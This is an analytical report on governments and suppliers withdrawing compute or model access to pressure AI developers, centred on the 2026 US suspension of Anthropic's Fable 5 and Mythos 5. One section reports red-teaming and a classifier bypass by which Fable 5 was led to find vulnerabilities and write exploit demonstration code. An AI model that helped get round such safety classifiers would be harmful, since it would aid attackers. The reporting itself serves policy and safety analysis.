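# Conditional Withdrawal of Compute or Model Access as Leverage over AI Developers

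## What can be withdrawn, and who can withdraw it?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and made commitments about future releases, and access returned the next day.

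The episode is an example of conditional withdrawal, which means cutting an AI developer off from something it needs and offering to give it back once the developer does as asked. Developers, the organisations that train AI models or build products on them, depend on chips, rented computing power, permission to sell their own models, and often other firms' models. Conditional withdrawal of any of these has four parts. A government or supplier makes a demand, which sets the condition that the developer must do something or stop doing it. It then cuts off access, and this suspension will end if the developer meets the condition. Somebody checks whether the developer has met it. The last part is restoration, when the developer gets its access back. If the threat alone persuades the developer, the suspension never happens.

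In practice, the terms of a withdrawal can be unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter gave no basis for the restriction and no end date beyond "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Six days later, four members of Congress were still asking which criteria would bring the models back, and who would decide, in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from the office of Rep. Liccardo. Access was then restored in steps. On 26 June, Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. When the department finally lifted the restriction, it kept the right to reimpose its licence requirement if Anthropic broke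 its commitments, according to a passage quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

### What a developer can lose

Developers train and run their models on specialised chips. A seller can refuse to deliver more of them, and any government whose export rules cover the chips can block the sale. In September 2022, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices disclosed that the US had barred them from selling their most advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*. Such a ban stops new shipments immediately, but it may not affect a developer for months because the developer keeps the chips it already owns. A developer that expects a ban can also buy chips beforehand, as Chinese companies were hurrying to do in the summer of 2023, when they sought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia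 chips.

Many developers rent computing power (compute) from cloud providers, which lets them use chips over the internet from anywhere, without physical access to them (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The provider can cut off this access quickly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates cutting off a whole account as "highly feasible" and describes the practice as already widely used. More selective restrictions are harder. A provider can see how big a job is and can probably tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, so it can stop a job or reduce the customer's allotment. But it cannot single out a particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data, which providers normally have no means of doing.

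A developer that loses its cloud account keeps its staff, its methods, any chips it owns, and any copies of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stored elsewhere. It can also move to a provider in a less regulated country, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats as the main limit on this kind of enforcement. Governments have less control over cloud access than over chips. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly cover cloud access, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), although the Commerce Department could write cloud restrictions into chip export licences. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives but is not yet law, would give the department direct authority over cloud access.

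Many developers don't train large models themselves. They build products that send queries to someone else's model, and the model's owner can refuse those queries at any time. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its business customers lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and coding environments for anything that called the two models, including software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest release. A developer that loses access keeps its own software and customers, and can usually switch to another model; Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. But it has to validate its product again on the new model and check what it has promised its customers. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model,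 one whose maker has published the weights, can keep running it whatever the maker later decides.

A government can also suspend a developer's permission to offer its own model. The US government did this to Anthropic in June, in what Greenberg Traurig calls the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Spencer Fane reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic kept the weights, its compute and the right to sell all its other models. It lost sales of the two models covered by the order, and part of its internal use of them because the order also applied to foreign nationals on its staff.

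Anthropic turned the models off itself, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, so this form of withdrawal depends on the developer being within reach of the government's courts. Sometimes a request is enough. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI complied while objecting that such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

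### Flows and stocks

How much a withdrawal hurts a developer depends a good deal on whether the resource is a flow or a stock. Cloud compute and answers from another firm's model are flows, which the developer uses as they arrive, so it has none left when the supplier stops providing them. Chips in the developer's own data centre and weights on its own disks are stocks, which the developer still has after a supplier cuts it off.

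A ban on chip deliveries stops a developer's computing capacity from growing but doesn't take away the chips it already has. This can still hurt the developer, because the compute needed for leading models grows quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023. At that rate, a leading model needs about four times as much compute as one from a year earlier, so a developer still using last year's chips falls behind by roughly that factor.

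Some American analysts have concluded that the US should rent out compute rather than sell chips. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling its H20 chip to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected that the arrangement gave up leverage and proposed offering China remote access for a fee (CNAS 2025). A commentary in Just Security likewise argued that lasting leverage could come from renting out compute and exporting American models and applications. The reasoning about rented compute seems right, because the provider can cut off access to it.

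However, that leverage exists only where the compute provider's government regulates remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as currently a path of least resistance for entities that export rules bar from buying the chips.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a proposal for chips that need a renewable licence. A cryptographic key unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another key. Whoever issued the keys could then suspend a chip long after selling it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the main objection is political rather than technical, since many states would refuse to let anyone else disable their hardware remotely. A lock on one chip also wouldn't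 restrict downloaded weights, which run just as well on a chip without a lock.

### Why compute is thought controllable

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues set out the case for governing AI through compute. They base their argument on how compute differs from data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, and on four properties they attribute to it: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few firms make it.

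Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A standard machine holding eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A building that uses this much power needs permits and a large power connection, and it usually shows up on satellite images. However, an outside observer cannot tell what the chips are computing.

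Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging it from the network. Published data and algorithms can't be withheld this way because anyone can easily copy them. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also easy to measure. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.

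The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most AI work uses, and a few large companies dominated cloud services. These figures are several years old, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the concentration might not last.

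Excludability makes compute governable, but the power to exclude belongs to whoever possesses the chip. A cloud provider can lock a developer out of chips in the provider's data centre. Once chips are delivered to the developer's own building, the supplier loses this leverage and the developer can lock out everyone else.

A developer that loses compute has trouble serving its current customers as well as training its next model. Most compute goes into running finished models; Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business.

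### Export licences and "is informed" letters

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues most licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. According to a BIS brochure for new exporters, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. The item can be software or technology, and it need not cross a border. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as a "deemed export", which is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees in the US.

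A company usually checks published rules to see whether it needs a licence. With an "is informed" letter, BIS tells one company directly that certain transactions now require one. In its guidance to industry, BIS (2024) explains that each letter lists the items or activities it covers, how to apply and what policy BIS will follow in judging the application. A company that proceeds without a licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach of the export rules. The letters can cover items that no rule controlled before, and BIS sometimes uses them to act before a rule is ready. In 2022, it sent them to chip companies before its general restrictions of 7 October on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

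The four members of Congress understood the Anthropic order to be a letter of this kind under section 744.22 of the export regulations. That section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows BIS to require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS then reviews applications with a presumption of denial. If the members read the order correctly, the section was an odd choice for a conditional suspension, because it is designed to keep items from certain users and does not set out what an applicant could do to earn approval. Lutnick instead ended the suspension with letters that removed the licence requirement, first for some users and then for all.

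### Suspension, fine, ban and denial

A rich developer can pay a fine and carry on as before, because it keeps its access. A suspension does more and more harm until the developer complies or replaces the access it lost. A permanent ban may do more harm than either, but once it is in force, the developer has nothing to gain by changing its conduct. The threat of a ban can still change that conduct beforehand, and banning one firm may deter others.

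Denial of a capability is harder to tell from a suspension, because a government can use the same chip licence for both. Gordon's 2023 article gives an example of each. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI, wanted the US to require every buyer of Nvidia chips to sign up at least to the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House that July. Under his proposal, a developer that signed would get its chips. By contrast, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the US was trying to "choke" China's military capacity. Signing a safety pledge would not have got a Chinese developer the most advanced chips, because Washington objected to the capability itself.

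Governments can also withhold chips to extract something from another government, such as a trade concession. The developer then loses access to the chips but cannot meet the condition, because only the other government can make the concession.

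## When does the threat of suspension change a developer's decision?

The threat of suspension changes a developer's decision only if refusing the condition looks worse than complying. If the developer refuses, it will probably lose access. If it complies, it takes on the burden of compliance and may lose access anyway, because the supplier misjudges its conduct, adds new demands or never meant to keep its promise.

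A small inequality makes the comparison explicit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out a good deal. Let L be the developer's monthly loss from a full cut-off and c the monthly cost of complying. Alternative suppliers make good a share s of the loss, so a cut-off really costs the developer (1 − s)L. Let p be the chance that it loses access if it refuses, and q the chance that it loses access even though it complies. On average, refusing then costs p(1 − s)L a month and complying costs c + q(1 − s)L. Complying is cheaper when

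c < (p − q)(1 − s)L

Suppose that a full cut-off would cost the developer $100 million a month and compliance would cost $20 million. Alternative suppliers could offset 30 per cent of the cut-off loss, leaving $70 million. The developer puts the chance of losing access at 0.7 if it refuses and 0.1 if it complies. Refusing therefore adds $42 million a month to its expected loss (0.6 × $70 million), which is more than the cost of compliance, so the developer complies. The table varies these numbers one at a time.

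| Case | (p − q)(1 − s)L | Decision when c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (p = 0.7, q = 0.1, s = 0.3) | 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 42 | Complies |
| Alternative suppliers replace more (s = 0.7) | 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 | Refuses |
| The promise is less reliable (q = 0.5) | 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 | Refuses |
| The threat is less likely to be carried out (p = 0.3) | 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 | Refuses |

Only the difference between p and q matters, so an unreliable promise weakens the pressure as much as an unreliable threat does. If p and q are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and the developer has no reason to comply, however much a cut-off would harm it. This happens when the developer's access to chips depends on a trade concession that only its government can make.

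The same inequality applies to a developer that has already lost access. Here p is the chance that access stays cut if the developer keeps refusing, and q is the chance that it stays cut even if the developer gives in. Losses from earlier months don't count, since neither choice recovers them. Suppose p is 0.9, but the supplier has named no terms for restoring access and the developer puts q at 0.6. The pressure is 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 21, which is barely enough to change the developer's decision. If the supplier publishes clear terms and q falls to 0.2, the pressure rises to 49, although the suspension is no harsher. The Commerce Department's June letter was open-ended, so Anthropic had to guess q.

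A company that one bad month could bankrupt will comply at lower odds of suspension than these averages imply. The cost of complying includes losing ground to rivals that face no such condition, so c should be lower when the condition binds every developer at once. The value of s tends to grow as the developer finds other sources. An inspector who misses breaches lowers p, and one who reports breaches that didn't happen raises q.

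### Whether the developer believes the threat

In his work on military crises, the political scientist Slantchev argues that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be in the threatener's own interest once the other side has refused. For a supplier, that depends largely on what the suspension would cost it. For example, a cloud provider might earn $40 million a month from a developer and value the developer's compliance at $10 million a month. A two-month suspension would cost the provider $80 million, which eight months of compliance would repay. If the developer can hold out for a year, the suspension would cost $480 million and take four years to repay. A developer that can do this calculation will think a suspension unlikely. It may be wrong, since a provider sometimes accepts a loss on one customer to show the others that it carries out its threats. A government that orders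 a suspension doesn't lose the sales itself, which makes its threat easier to believe, although the companies that do lose them will complain to it.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military bargaining, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make someone act. A deterrer can set up the threat and wait. To compel, the side making the threat often has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives way, so it has to choose a punishment that it can itself tolerate for that long.

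Telling a developer that it will lose compute if it breaks an existing safety commitment is deterrence. Cutting it off until it adopts a new safeguard is compellence, which is harder for several reasons. Schelling points out that "do nothing" is a clear instruction, while "do something" leaves open what to do and how much. Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. For example, a supplier gains nothing by threatening a cut-off next week if the safeguard it demands takes three months to build.

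A suspension can also be too severe to be useful. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden, until the mate points out that a dead man can't tell them where it is. Similarly, if a suspension ruins the developer, nobody is left to meet the condition.

Schelling's example of a successful cut-off dates from June 1945. French troops had occupied part of northern Italy, the Aosta Valley, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. Few suspensions of a modern AI developer would have all of Truman's advantages. The French had no other source of supplies, so s was close to zero. They knew exactly what they had to do, and Truman could resume deliveries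 as easily as he had stopped them.

### Whether the developer believes the promise

Every threat of this kind includes a promise that a developer which complies will keep its access or get it back. Schelling held that a threat has to offer a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will save him. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, makes the same point by requiring that the pain seem contingent on the victim's behaviour. A deterrer demonstrates this promise daily by not shooting people who stay back. Someone practising compellence has no such record in the current case and must rely on having kept their word in earlier ones.

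In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro write that a target weighs how likely the challenger is to punish refusal (in effect, p) and how likely it is to hold back after compliance (in effect, 1 − q). They argue that a strong state can easily carry out its threats, which raises p, but can just as easily come back with further demands, which raises q. More power may therefore make coercion more or less effective, and a strong state needs a reputation for restraint.

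The researchers tested this in March 2018 with a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied two facts in the story. Experts said that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and China had either kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam to reopen it.

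Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. It had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, so a reputation for keeping deals need not make a challenger look weak. The respondents were ordinary citizens judging an invented crisis, so the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to company boards.

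Superiority helped China on balance, but the median respondent initially thought the threat only as likely as not to be carried out. Cebul and colleagues note that when a threat is already highly credible, extra power may add little to its credibility while substantially weakening the assurance. A government's threat against a company in its own jurisdiction is usually highly credible already, so p is close to 1. A further show of toughness can hardly raise p, but may well raise q.

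Iraq shows how a credible threat can fail when the target has no assurance that compliance will spare it. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to UN weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether it complied or not. In 2002 and 2003, Washington would not promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons. In *The Art of Coercion*, a study of pressure on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, Pauly (2025) writes that strong states get their way only about a third of the time. He attributes many of the failures to targets that expected punishment either way, and describes an "assurance dilemma" in which making a threat more credible makes the promise not to punish compliance less credible.

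Restoration terms can create the same dilemma. Schelling says that when compliance means good conduct over a long period, the challenger needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the punishment. The Commerce Department kept that ability by reserving the right to reimpose Anthropic's licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. A company that keeps its commitments therefore has some protection. A right to reimpose the requirement for any reason would have kept p just as high but also raised q.

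### Excluding a rule-breaker

Withdrawal of access is an old way of enforcing rules without police. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) defines outcasting as denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership, and traces the practice from medieval Iceland to the World Trade Organization. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, countries can suspend trade privileges with a member that breaks the rules, instead of retaliating by releasing ozone-destroying chemicals of their own, which would harm everybody. A compute provider that enforces a safety rule similarly protects the wider public by withholding something the developer wants for private reasons.

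Outcasting needs no force when the benefit depends entirely on those who withdraw it, as when a cloud provider stops serving a developer. Outcasting is weaker when the excluded party has to obey. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of a port that forbids a substandard oil tanker to sail. If the crew decide to leave anyway, somebody has to stop them. The June order against Anthropic was of this weaker kind, since it relied on the company to turn off its own models.

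Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting has limits. It does little to a country such as Burma, which had so few ties left that other states had almost nothing to withdraw. It also fails when nobody detects the breach, and it favours the powerful. After Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling, an arbitrator let it suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not done so by the time Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, and they point out that it bought 58 per cent of its imports from the United States. A small cloud company whose largest customer is a leading AI developer would be in much the same position.

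Too much exclusion can also destroy the cooperation it is supposed to protect, because every exclusion is a refusal to cooperate. Hathaway and Shapiro think this is why most modern outcasting regimes require some kind of adjudication first. A ruling slows the process and usually keeps the penalty in proportion.

Proportionate threats are also useful when the supplier and the developer deal with each other repeatedly, because the developer can break its promises in small steps. Schelling illustrates these "salami tactics" with a child told to stay out of the water. The child dips its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and never takes a step big enough to provoke a row. Similarly, a developer that has promised outside testing before each release might give an untested model to ten customers as a preview, and later to a thousand. Threatening a full cut-off won't deter the ten-customer preview,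 because nobody believes the supplier would carry out the threat over so little.

A threat to cut supply is easier to believe when the cut is small. Suppose that the breach saves the developer $2 million a month and the supplier responds with a partial cut that would cost the developer $5 million before substitution, a twentieth of the loss from a full cut-off. With the starting values for p, q and s, the pressure is 0.6 × 0.7 × $5 million = $2.1 million, just enough to make the breach unprofitable. The supplier gives up little revenue and can restore the allotment the following month. Restoring it promptly also builds the record of kept promises that makes the supplier's larger assurances believable. The developer may come to treat small penalties as a fee, so the penalties have to increase for repeated breaches.

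### What sanctions research found

Researchers have counted economic sanctions between states for decades, while no long record exists of suspended AI developers. The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), whose basic formula resembles the inequality in that the target must lose more by defying than by complying. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* examines 174 episodes from 1914 to 2000, splitting some by goal or phase to give 204 observations. It scores each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success.

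By that measure sanctions succeeded in 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 per cent. They succeeded more often when the demand was modest, such as the release of a political prisoner (51 per cent), than when it was regime change (31 per cent). They worked in 46 per cent of cases between countries on cordial terms and in only 19 per cent between antagonists. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of national income, compared with 1.6 per cent for failed ones, excluding the extreme case of Iraq.

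Successful episodes were also shorter, averaging 4.4 years against 8.4 for failures. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that sanctions should start hard, since gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers, though they concede that failure itself prolongs episodes. Their conclusion is in tension with the case for small responses, but both can be right. A developer has little reason to change supplier over a minor penalty and much more reason to if it faces a slowly tightening campaign over something it values.

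Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, strongly disputed the 34 per cent figure. He re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible. Five cases met all three conditions, which lowers the success rate to about 4 per cent of the 115 cases. He attributed 18 of the others to force, such as India's four-day conquest of Hyderabad. He found no meaningful concession in 8 cases, classed 6 as trade disputes and called 3 indeterminate.

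Some of this gap reflects different definitions of "success." The political scientist David Baldwin considers whether the two camps are talking about different things. Pape's stricter test seems more relevant to a supplier, because a cloud company can't turn to military force if suspension fails. But Pape's recount covers only the older set of cases, which Hufbauer and colleagues later revised and enlarged.

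Both counts may also miss the cases where pressure worked best. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede as soon as it is threatened. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore argues from game-theoretic models that most successes should come before sanctions are imposed. Suppose 60 of 100 threats bring immediate concessions, the other 40 lead to sanctions, and 10 of those 40 targets then concede. Pressure has worked 70 times in 100, but a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions sees 10 successes in 40.

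Hufbauer and colleagues include a similar case, in which South Korea gave up plans for a nuclear reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s under mild American pressure, at no measurable economic cost. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 at the White House's request would not appear on any list of suspensions.

Researchers need records of threats as well as sanctions to study the problem properly. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) provides a dataset of both. These data have not settled the question, and tests of one bargaining model on them found little evidence that states behave as the model predicts, especially once sanctions are in force.

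Selection may also inflate the success rate of threats, because governments probably threaten the targets they expect to yield, and private threats that fail may go unrecorded. So even if the rate is high, a supplier can't infer that its own threat would work as well against a developer it didn't choose for weakness. Once a suspension is in force, the developer is less likely to yield, since it has often already heard the threat and refused. That doesn't hold for a surprise suspension such as Anthropic's, which left the company hardly any chance to give in beforehand.

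### From states to firms

Pape attributes the failures to nationalism, which makes populations willing to suffer for a cause, and to governments' ability to shift the pain onto groups with no political voice. Companies mostly lack these protections because their investors can sell their shares and their customers can leave. Pape excluded trade disputes from his count because targets in those disputes choose whatever makes them richer, whereas targets of sanctions weigh political aims against money. An ordinary commercial developer looks more like a party to a trade dispute, and Pape does not deny that economic pressure can be useful there.

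A developer also has more to lose than a state under sanctions. Even successful sanctions cost their targets only a few per cent of national income on average, while a developer that loses its compute or its main model can lose most of its revenue. A company may also be able to enforce an assurance in court if it has a contract or a statute to rely on, an option that states seldom have.

Other differences make a company more likely to resist. It can move its work to another provider much faster than a country can rearrange its trade. Some founders and employees care about more than profit, and a company that believes a condition is wrong in principle may refuse even when the inequality implies that it should comply. A developer with a government behind it can draw on subsidies and national feeling, so the findings about states apply to it more or less directly.

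For these reasons, neither 34 per cent nor 4 per cent is a usable forecast of how AI developers will respond. The patterns behind those figures are a better guide, because they follow from the same reasoning about costs and promises. Modest demands should succeed more often than sweeping ones, and pressure should work better on a developer that wants to keep its supplier than on one already planning to leave.

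## What did the US government obtain by cutting off Anthropic?

The US government put pressure on Anthropic twice in 2026, with different results. In June the Commerce Department forced the company to switch off its two newest models, and 18 days later the department had obtained a new safeguard and promises about future releases. The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since autumn 2025 to drop its limits on military use of its models, and in February it threatened to shut the company out. When Anthropic refused to give up two of the limits, the Pentagon barred it from defence work. By late November the Pentagon did not have the contract it wanted, and the two sides were still in court.

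### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software against attack.

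Anthropic reports that before the launch, it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic said at launch that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report and issued its order on 12 June.

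The two sides disagree about what happened in between, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

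Anthropic's statement of 12 June doesn't mention any such request. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

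Sacks and Anthropic could both be right, since Sacks describes a request and Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. That supports Sacks's account of the withdrawal request but leaves open whether Anthropic also refused to fix the flaw. If it did, the government got a fix by cutting access that it couldn't get by asking. If Anthropic refused only to take the model down, the government might have gotten the same fix without cutting access.

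Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with officials and Amazon, and checked whether other models could do what Fable had done. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these findings are right, the suspension denied attackers very little, because they could have used Kimi instead.

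Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself, so the comparison needs outside support. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* provides a little, describing the abilities in the Amazon report as, by all accounts, short of cutting-edge. But the comparison covers only the simple vulnerabilities in that report. A bypass that works on simple flaws might also work on difficult ones, where Fable's underlying model is far stronger than Haiku. Anthropic says the technique did not expose that greater ability, but Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon implies that it did.

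### How access came back

The June letter named no terms. In the talks that followed, US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei, who had quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon for months, kept out of the way, which reduced the friction.

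The government had its own reasons to end the cutoff quickly. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the National Security Agency had been using the latest Mythos model and lost access along with everyone else. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks but didn't mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable. When the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" suggests more than the voluntary arrangement called for in an executive order of 2 June, under which the government would see some leading models up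 to 30 days before other trusted partners did.

### What Anthropic gave in return

By the end of June, Anthropic had delivered only one thing, a new classifier. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security holes, which could come from a defender or an attacker. As a safety margin, they also block requests that are probably harmless. A minor bypass may only let through requests in this margin, and nothing dangerous. Anthropic places the Amazon technique in the margin, as a borderline case.

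Fable already had a wider safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and some security professionals had complained that it blocked routine defensive work. The new classifier flags harmless requests even more often, during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't compare the gain in safety with the loss to users, who had no part in the negotiations.

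Officials at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view fairly, the old safeguards look like weak grounds for an emergency order.

Everything else the government obtained was a promise. Anthropic says its commitments include both existing work and new proposals but doesn't say which are which, so the division below follows its wording as closely as possible.

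| Area | Before the order | Promised on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Nearly two years of testing with US government partners | Wider early access to new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's evaluators |
| Information | Published reports on threats and misuse | Prompt notice of serious bypasses, new safeguards for the government to test, and threat reports ahead of publication |
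| Joint research | Some work with government on AI security | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of compute for government testing and research |
| Industry standards | Work with officials on the approach behind the 2 June executive order | Help in developing a voluntary security standard for all leading developers |

Much of the right-hand column extends what Anthropic was already doing. The company didn't say how many staff or how much compute it would commit, or how early "early access" would be, so it will be hard to tell whether it has kept its word. Some of the promises also suited Anthropic. Amodei had called for the government to have power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky in an essay published days before the order, and a common standard would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

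The suspension also gave the government a way to hold Anthropic to its commitments, which may be worth more to it than the classifier. Before June, Anthropic cooperated with government testers because it chose to. Now it also risks the return of the licence requirement if it breaks its commitments.

The government also gained some influence over Anthropic's main competitor. Wingrove and Metz connect the order with OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But the order cut off defenders for two weeks or more. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said the controls restricted only organisations that badly needed to test their own systems. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable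 was allowing sales of high-end AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts come from Judge Rita Lin's ruling on the dispute in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

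In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and it worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

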